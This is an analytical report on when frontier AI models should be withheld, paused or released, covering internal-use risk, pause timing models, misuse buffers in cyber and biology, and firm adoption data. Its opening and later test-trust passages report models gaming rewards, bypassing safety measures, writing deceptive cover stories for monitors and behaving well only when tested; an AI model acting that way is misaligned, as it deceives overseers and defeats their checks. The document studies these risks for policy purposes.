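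The sources describe two main technical concerns. As models become more capable, they get better at gaming the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and may bypass safety measures if cheating earns a higher score. The most advanced internal models have also shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These are good reasons not to release a model, and equally good reasons to worry about using it in-house, where any monitors it deceives are the developer's own.

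Anthropic made much the same point in its reply. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

The report is hard to check because its sources are anonymous and Mills does not say how many employees hold each view. But Anthropic's reply is on the record, and some of the company's recent decisions are consistent with it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Unlike a delay in release, that delay reduces what the model can do inside the company.

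Withholding a model from the public still lowers some of the risk, because release increases the number of copies running, the number of people instructing them and the number of systems the copies have permission to change. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every million tasks. If staff give it 100,000 tasks a day, it fails about once every ten days. If customers give it another 50 million tasks a day, it fails about 50 more times a day, sometimes in banks and hospitals. Keeping the model in-house would prevent more than 99% of these failures.

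Counting failures can mislead, though, because an internal model may be working on the code that trains its successor or the security systems that contain it. In this example, internal and external use would do equal harm if the average internal failure were 500 times as harmful as the average external one. That ratio seems far too high for deleted files and leaked documents, but it may be too low if one internal failure could lead to a permanent loss of control. Withholding a model therefore protects well against frequent, moderate accidents but poorly against the rare disaster that alignment researchers fear most. Withholding it does make it easier to switch off, because no customers depend on it yet.

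### Early and late pauses

To reduce the risk inside the company, a developer has to delay internal use or the creation of the next model, and then decide when the delay will help most. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject only for himself, calls slowing or steering AI development for safety "capability restraint". He argues that at each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. AI may end up doing most of the alignment research, but that research will still take time.

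Carlsmith prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next stage once a developer meets them. This lengthens the time between creating one model and creating the next. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers make a lot of progress, followed by the same race as before.

Even rivals may have reason to slow down together. With Carlsmith's illustrative numbers, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country has a strong case for rushing too. But if the competitor is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh the extra power the country might gain. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever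 others do.

He doubts that a worldwide pause could last for decades, mainly because better algorithms are hard to detect and restrict. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He does expect that a large coalition of countries could restrict computing power well enough to gain at least a few years. With so little time available, it matters a lot when the pause begins.

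Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case for pausing late. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if a safe superintelligence developed medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as

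(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

People can also wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's simplest model of this choice, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g). The formula gives these waits:

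| Initial risk | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done. It is also short when the initial risk is modest and safety improves slowly, because people would keep dying of other causes while the risk barely fell.

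These results are very sensitive to the death rate. Carlsmith uses 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, while Bostrom uses 2.5%. Putting Carlsmith's rate into the formula lengthens the shortest wait in the table from eight months to more than 11 years. This comparison overstates the difference because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Carlsmith also objects, more basically, that ignoring future generations is a glaring moral omission. By his rough calculation, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

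Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on a more detailed model, in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can probe it directly and use it to help with safety research. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, describes the idea as possibly sensible but risky.

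A pause of this kind delays general release, but not creation. In Bostrom's model, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so the system does no harm while researchers study it. But a misaligned system might cause a catastrophe before launch. Suppose six months of study would cut the risk at launch from 20% to 10%, but each month the system had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe from inside the laboratory. The total risk with the pause would be about 13%, still well below 20%. If the monthly chance were 2%, the total would be about 20%, and the pause would not reduce the risk. The value of a late pause therefore depends heavily on how well the developer can contain the system.

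Any plan that relies on studying the finished system depends on whether tests can be trusted. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. He starts with seven equally likely risk levels between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. After one pass, the average falls to about 20%, even without any safety improvements. But a system that recognises tests and behaves well during them would pass regardless of its real risk, so a pass should leave the estimate at 50%. If reports of models writing cover stories are accurate, this is a serious weakness in such plans.

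### Systems too dangerous to create

Some critics think a sufficiently capable system is too dangerous to create, even for study. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nations should ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve alignment, and would use the time gained by a ban to enhance human intelligence first. A researcher quoted by Mills similarly worries that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", after which many current safety methods would stop working.

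Slowing down would not satisfy these critics. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had earlier likened Amodei's proposals to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop, but he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day waiting period. Häggström also rejects Bostrom's paper, which he regards as an argument for accelerating AI.

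Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but disagrees with the plan. He expects that enhancing human brains and then waiting for the enhanced people to solve alignment would take more than a decade, probably longer than a pause would last. He also thinks abandoning technical work on alignment would be misguided, because there are realistic scenarios in which success depends on it. Supporters of a ban could reply that a short pause does little good if someone then builds a system nobody can control.

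The disagreement depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about the next level of capability from systems that are still weak enough to contain. If they can, the best time to pause is after developers have such a system and before they create a stronger one. Current models seem to fit this description. They have done damage, but their developers can still study them and shut them down. At some higher level of capability, developers will lose that ability, and delaying release will no longer be enough. Since nobody knows where that level is, it seems wise to pause earlier than Bostrom's model recommends.

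### How internal use brings the next model forward

Internal use makes it harder to find time for such a pause, because each model can help its developer build the next. One sign of this is the steep rise in the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, which reached 26% in August 2026. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figures are better evidence of the rise than of the exact share. Results on a separate test, CORE-Bench, support the general trend. It measures whether AI systems can reproduce published research using the original code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later.

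AI can lead more of the research without making it much faster. In September, Anthropic found that its pace had not shown a sustained doubling. It estimated the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's interval includes both of Anthropic's figures and a full doubling, so the estimates don't really conflict.

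METR's estimate was higher than the one for Haiku partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. So when a company withholds its best models, outsiders may not see that its internal progress is accelerating.

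Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several limits of the measurement that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was still confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and one person's productivity is different from a company's speed. If AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would go only 1.9 times as fast. Human review is one part that has lagged behind, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking Claude's code had become the bottleneck.

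AI can shorten the time available for safety work without replacing researchers. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, yet it had already sped up the models' improvement. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work.

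*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report by saying that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but withholding the information leaves the public unable to judge how much time remains.

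### What a waiting period costs

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is meant to slow this feedback. Its effect on the next model depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the new model multiplies research speed by s, and staff must use older models for the first w days. In that time they do w days' worth of work at the old speed, which would have taken w/s days with the new model. The wait therefore costs at most

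w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s) days

| Speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | about 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | about 13 days | 81 days |

METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's recent pace to its pace before October 2025. It includes the combined effect of several models and anything else that changed, so it is not an estimate of s. If four models had contributed equally to the whole increase, each would have multiplied the pace by about 1.17. With that speedup, a 14-day wait would delay the next model by about two days.

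The formula assumes that research progress determines when the next model arrives, and that without the wait, staff would have had the full benefit of the new model from the first day. In practice the loss is often smaller. The next training run may be waiting for chips anyway, or the company may need a week to test the new model before anyone can use it. Researchers can also spend the wait on work that doesn't need the new model. The formula also treats s as constant. If the new model would have kept improving the company's research tools during the wait, the loss could be larger, but it could not exceed w days, because the company could resume its original plan when the wait ended.

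A waiting period has more effect as AI takes over more of the research. If only the newest model were good enough to build its successor, 90-day waits would limit a developer to about four generations a year, while 14-day waits would allow up to 26. Häggström supposes there will be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay the last generation by at most 84 days, or by 42 days if each new model doubled the speed of research. Under the same doubling assumption, six 90-day waits would delay it by 270 days.

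A wait also gives people time to study the new model, whether or not it delays the next one. If the new model doubles the speed of safety research too, and safety staff can use it throughout a 14-day wait, they can do 28 days' work at the old speed while capabilities researchers, without it, do 14. They may also find a fault before the model can pass it on. But studying the model means running it, so good containment matters from the first day of the wait.

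## Misuse: the time between the first capable model and wide access

Misuse by outsiders, unlike misalignment, becomes a risk only once they have access to the model or one just as capable. How much the risk then grows depends on what they could already do without that access and on the model's safeguards.

### Who has the model, and with what safeguards

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attack to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. Each attacker starts with some of the rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or staff, and AI can add others. A model that explains uranium enrichment is of little use to a novice with no uranium or centrifuges, but it might be much more useful to a state with a civilian nuclear industry. A new model therefore most increases the danger from attackers who lacked only a rung or two.

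How much a model helps with hacking can depend on its safeguards. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports a test in which Anthropic gave a model multi-stage hacking tasks under different safeguard settings. The public settings stopped the model at the first prompt every time. The settings for vetted defenders blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The settings for professional penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50 attempts, as many as it did with no safeguards. Anthropic ran this test itself, and a determined criminal might find ways around the public settings.

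Criminals also use weaker models. The misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that Anthropic (2026) describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which it sells to the public. Holding back Mythos could not have prevented these cases.

### Toner's case against lasting nonproliferation

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI will make it much easier to hack power grids or release new pathogens, that some people will certainly try, that nobody can reliably stop them today, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. Many people who worry about misuse conclude from this that governments must keep dangerous models from spreading, but Toner disagrees.

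Toner is responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models, and require safeguards. She thinks each of these measures could be useful for a while. If they were used permanently to keep dangerous models from terrorists, she thinks they would fail and seriously damage people's freedom.

Toner's reason is that any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on the few organisations that can afford the largest computing clusters. But a policy meant to stop novices from hacking the power grid has to restrict one fixed level of capability. Toner compares the second policy to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually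 have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner also argues that if dangerous capabilities are going to spread anyway, people need to prepare for them. She rejects the view, common among supporters of open-weight models, that the argument can end once we accept that the capabilities will spread. The time available to prepare, which she calls the adaptation buffer, is the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers can't do it yet. The buffer's value depends on the defensive work done during it. Some of that work uses AI, such as searching software for flaws, but much of it doesn't, such as training the staff of water companies or planning how to restore services after an attack.

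Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping frontier models private for a time and delaying open-weight equivalents, which makes it end later. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities more clearly, so that it starts earlier. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

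She may disagree less than it seems with people who favour restrictions. She finds that many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two, which she could support. She limits her argument to misuse, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

### Delaying creation and delaying spread

Delaying a capability's creation can give defenders less help than delaying its spread by the same amount. If a defence takes D months to build and work on it starts in month B, and the capability is widespread from month S, people are exposed for

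B + D − S months

or not at all if the result is negative.

In an invented example, experts clearly foresee a capability in month 0, a developer creates it in month 12, and it is widespread by month 20. One defence takes 14 months and needs the new model, perhaps to find the software flaws that the model could exploit. Another, such as building vaccine factories, takes 30 months but needs no AI, so work on it starts in month 0.

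| | Created | Widespread | Exposure, defence that needs the model | Exposure, defence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | Month 12 | Month 20 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Creation and spread both delayed 6 months | Month 18 | Month 26 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Only spread delayed 6 months | Month 12 | Month 26 | None | 4 months |
| Only creation delayed 6 months | Month 18 | Month 20 | 12 months | 10 months |

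If a creation delay moves the whole sequence later, the buffer after creation stays at eight months. The delay still postpones the attacks, and it helps the vaccine factories as much as a spread delay would. But it does not shorten the exposure for defenders who need the model, because they also start six months later.

The scenario in the last row could happen if the leading developers paused while smaller ones kept improving and reached the capability on their original dates. The pause would then shorten the buffer by six months.

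All this assumes that somebody acts on the forecast. If governments don't pay for the factories until the capability exists, delaying creation doesn't shorten the exposure for either defence. Delaying creation therefore helps most when people already know what to build, can build it without the new model, and have started.

### Cyber: many flaws found, fewer fixed

Software is a good test of the adaptation buffer, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's owner first. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, and warned that defending the world's software "might take years". The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known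 for its security. The maintainers fixed it before the announcement.

In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with the older Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software.

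Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches had been released by October, equal to about 7% of the flaws found. The true share is probably higher, because the figures come from a survey of 33 organisations and Todd notes that fewer than half disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

Progress on open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, has been slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a sceptical count by a security company, found that Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November and that maintainers had fixed 217 of them, or 0.6%. This measure is harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. A breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) implies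 that Anthropic had reported about 5,100 distinct flaws to maintainers, who had fixed about 4% of those. Many of the unreported candidates were waiting for someone to check them. In early October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

By 30 November, confirmed patches had risen to 629 out of 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). At the average rate since April, fixing the rest would take more than four years. At November's apparent rate, it would take less than a year. However, part of November's jump may come from better counting, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

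The shortage is mostly of people. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Poor reports make this worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Companies have patched their own code faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google also patched all 62 catalogued flaws that an unreleased Claude model had found in Chrome.

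A patch protects people only once they install it, and none of these totals counts installations. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos, the model built eight working exploits without help. Installation can be especially slow in critical infrastructure, where a successful attack could do the most harm.

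The time available to fix each flaw is also shrinking. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. Vendors of critical infrastructure can agree a longer timetable. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, which supports its reasoning. VulnCheck thinks the number rose because other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

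Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. This is weak evidence either that early access prevented attacks or that Mythos was never dangerous, because attackers use only about 1% of known flaws, whether people or AI found them. Also, if a defender fixes a flaw before criminals discover it, nobody can tell whether the criminals would have used it.

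Early access still seems to have been worthwhile. Mythos existed by February, and Anthropic judged that a Chinese open-weight model nearly matched it at exploits in October. Most outside partners got Mythos in about April, so they had it for roughly six of those eight months. Well-staffed companies fixed thousands of flaws in that time, but much of the open-source world was still working through its reports when the period ended.

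### Biology: slow defences and physical barriers

In biology, a new model helps defenders less directly. Toner suggests defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. AI could help with some of these, but people still have to run clinical trials and build factories. Even writing rules can take longer than a typical buffer. CSIS reports that the US government's update to its DNA screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

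A few failures can also do much more harm in biology than in cyber. A company that secures 95% of its computers has usually prevented a good deal of harm, but a contagious pathogen can spread from a single release. As an invented example, if 20 groups each had a 1% chance of releasing one, the chance of at least one release would be 18%. With 200 groups it would be 87%, and halving each group's chance would only reduce that to 63%. This is why keeping a biological capability from spreading widely is valuable, and why defences have to limit outbreaks as well as prevent attacks.

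Nobody knows how close AI has brought novices to such an attack. The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Of the participants, 77, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

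The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but this difference was also just short of statistical significance. AI users got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

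So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks. A later analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for those models and users. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

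Written tests have produced more alarming results. In a study cited by CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The trial suggests that much of this advantage disappears in the laboratory. Experts may gain more from models than non-experts do. In August 2026, researchers reported using specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria. Of the nearly 300 they made, 16 were viable, but the work required trained scientists and extensive laboratory testing.

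The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models but not about current ones. Its results came out nearly eight months after it began, about as long as the whole buffer for Mythos. By then an open-weight model roughly matched GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the trial, on Epoch AI's general index. If work on vaccines or screening starts only after laboratory proof of a danger, the buffer may already be over. Delaying creation is more useful here than in cyber, because many of the defences don't depend on the new model.

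### Objections to relying on the buffer

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and says she wouldn't like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years alongside economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also make models that have already spread much better at hacking overnight, leaving almost no buffer. She replies that trying to restrict access forever would not solve this either. Partial defensive work still helps in cyber, where defenders can fix the most exposed systems first. It helps less in biology, where half a vaccine programme may protect nobody, so the case for longer restrictions is stronger there.

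Theft could end the buffer without anyone noticing. Propelex (2026), a security vendor, concludes from the unauthorised access to Mythos in April that controlled access is always temporary. Good security makes theft less likely, and defenders can also plan as if the buffer may already be over, by fixing the worst flaws first and watching for unexpected attacks. A government that stole the weights to gain an advantage would have some reason to keep them secret, so its theft would not immediately give every criminal access to the model.

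Delaying the spread of a capability does little against states, which may have it from the start through their own research or spies and already employ skilled hackers. Defences built during the delay can still help, because patching a flaw stops everyone from exploiting it, including a government that had secretly used it for years. States also have more to fear from retaliation than terrorist groups do, though this has not stopped them from hacking each other.

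Restricted access also gives a few organisations power over everyone else. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos first, and Techzine reports that in June it expanded the programme to about 200 organisations, reportedly including NATO. HaystackID points out that defenders outside the programme faced the same threats without the tool. The Next Web reported that independent researchers could not check Anthropic's claims about the model. The US government now helps decide who gets the least restricted versions, and a foreign bank or utility may not want to depend on its approval.

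Members fix software that everyone uses, so outsiders benefit too, which partly answers the objection. Anthropic has also widened access. Since October, regional hospitals, local utilities and individual researchers have been able to apply for the most basic tier, which includes a version of Mythos. But the company still decides who qualifies, and it has the strongest capabilities itself whether or not anyone else gets them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. That would answer more of the objection than adding members does, especially if the body could also decide when restrictions should end.

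## Societal adaptation: time to adjust to AI in use

Most social disruption requires many people to use a capability, whereas a few criminals can do great harm with one that hardly anyone else has. A model that could do an accountant's job puts no accountants out of work until firms use it that way, which may be years after its release. The effect on jobs therefore depends less on when a model first exists than on how quickly people adopt it and how well prepared everyone else is when they do.

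### Changing AI, or changing what surrounds it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability-modifying measures from adaptation. Capability-modifying measures, such as pauses, withheld models and chip controls, change which capabilities developers create or who can get them. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the resulting harm. Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

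In their account, AI causes harm through a chain of steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three steps. People can avoid the dangerous use by making it harder or more costly, defend against it to reduce the initial harm, or remedy the damage afterwards.

One example from Bernardi and colleagues is an election in which somebody uses AI to fake a video of a candidate, voters believe it, and the result no longer reflects what they want. To avoid this, governments can criminalise election interference, and social media platforms can require proof that a new account belongs to a human. To defend against it, camera makers and publishers can attach records of where genuine footage came from. To remedy it, officials can investigate openly and, in an extreme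 case, rerun the vote. The researchers offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that they would work.

Societies adapt by repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it into practice and measuring the result. This cycle can be very slow. Governments, for example, took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, a capability-modifying measure, because it gives people more time to go through the cycle. Toner's adaptation buffer is based on much the same idea.

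### Where use sets the pace

Before an employer can do without staff, it has to buy an AI system, trust it and reorganise work around it. Schools have less time to adjust, because pupils need only a phone to use AI and can change how they do homework long before an exam board changes its papers. Courts usually consider a new problem only when somebody brings a case.

Average use of AI is a poor guide to its political effects, because a handful of people can flood an election with fakes. Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, politicians can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, even if hardly anyone is making fakes. Expectations can disrupt jobs too, since a firm that thinks next year's model will do a trainee's work may stop hiring trainees now.

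### How many firms use AI

The best American evidence comes from a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that did rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. As a crude forecast, half of American firms would be using AI in about three years if the share kept rising at that pace.

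The latest figure is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in late October 24.2% of firms said they used AI, slightly fewer than in the previous survey. But the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The questionnaire now uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, after an order from President Trump, but nobody has shown that the new term caused this rise. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

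Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and about the same share were using it at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Counting firms understates how many workers are affected, because big firms use AI more. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers. The chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows AI use among firms with at least 250 employees reaching 40.7% by October.

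Other sources give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. In payment data, over half of businesses were paying for AI in September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small firms that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI. These sources cover different groups and measure AI use differently, so they don't really contradict the Census.

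The survey results are more consistent in showing that most of this use is shallow. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the Census data, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs alumni had built AI fully into their core operations.

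Spending is even more uneven. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (econlab, 2026), a newsletter that uses data from the payments company Ramp, reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median in the top 1% of firms was $10,200. Disruption depends on this deeper use, which is so far concentrated in a few firms, mostly in technology, finance and technical services.

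### What has happened to jobs

Nine in ten of those executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Among AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% had not changed their workforce because of it, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some. This is decent evidence against mass unemployment so far. But Yotzov and colleagues first published their results in February 2026, before the year's most capable models went on general sale. Firms can also hire fewer beginners while total employment stays stable.

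The evidence on early-career workers is more worrying. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records. They first reported in August 2025 that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to that of less exposed workers. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly.

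Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Job advertisements for software developers began falling before ChatGPT came out. The Stanford economists replied that the gap remained when they compared workers inside the same firm and when they left out technology companies. These checks account for shocks that hit a whole firm equally, but not for firms having hired too many juniors specifically in exposed jobs.

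The Census figures are another reason to doubt that AI caused the early part of the gap. The gap began to open in late 2022, but fewer than 5% of firms were using AI in production at the beginning of 2024. The largest employers may have adopted AI first, and staff may have used ChatGPT without telling their employers, so AI could still have had some effect, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The cause matters for policy, since slowing the use of AI would not help young people who can't find work because of interest rates.

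### Slow institutions and fast machines

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the economy can change only as fast as people, organisations and laws adapt, and that better models do little to speed this up. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because replacing the steam engine gained owners little until they also redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

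Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a capable enough system would work like a remote employee. A firm could give it an email account and some instructions without redesigning anything. Firms would struggle to fit weaker models into their work, and AI use could then jump when such a system arrived.

Surveys of what holds firms back partly support each side. In MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 41% of American small-business workers say it is unclear how AI applies to their business, and 41% mention a lack of skills. A very capable system might solve both problems by itself. But 47% worry about privacy or security, and dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) reports that European firms complain of legal uncertainty and high costs. A better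 model does not settle legal questions such as who pays for its mistakes.

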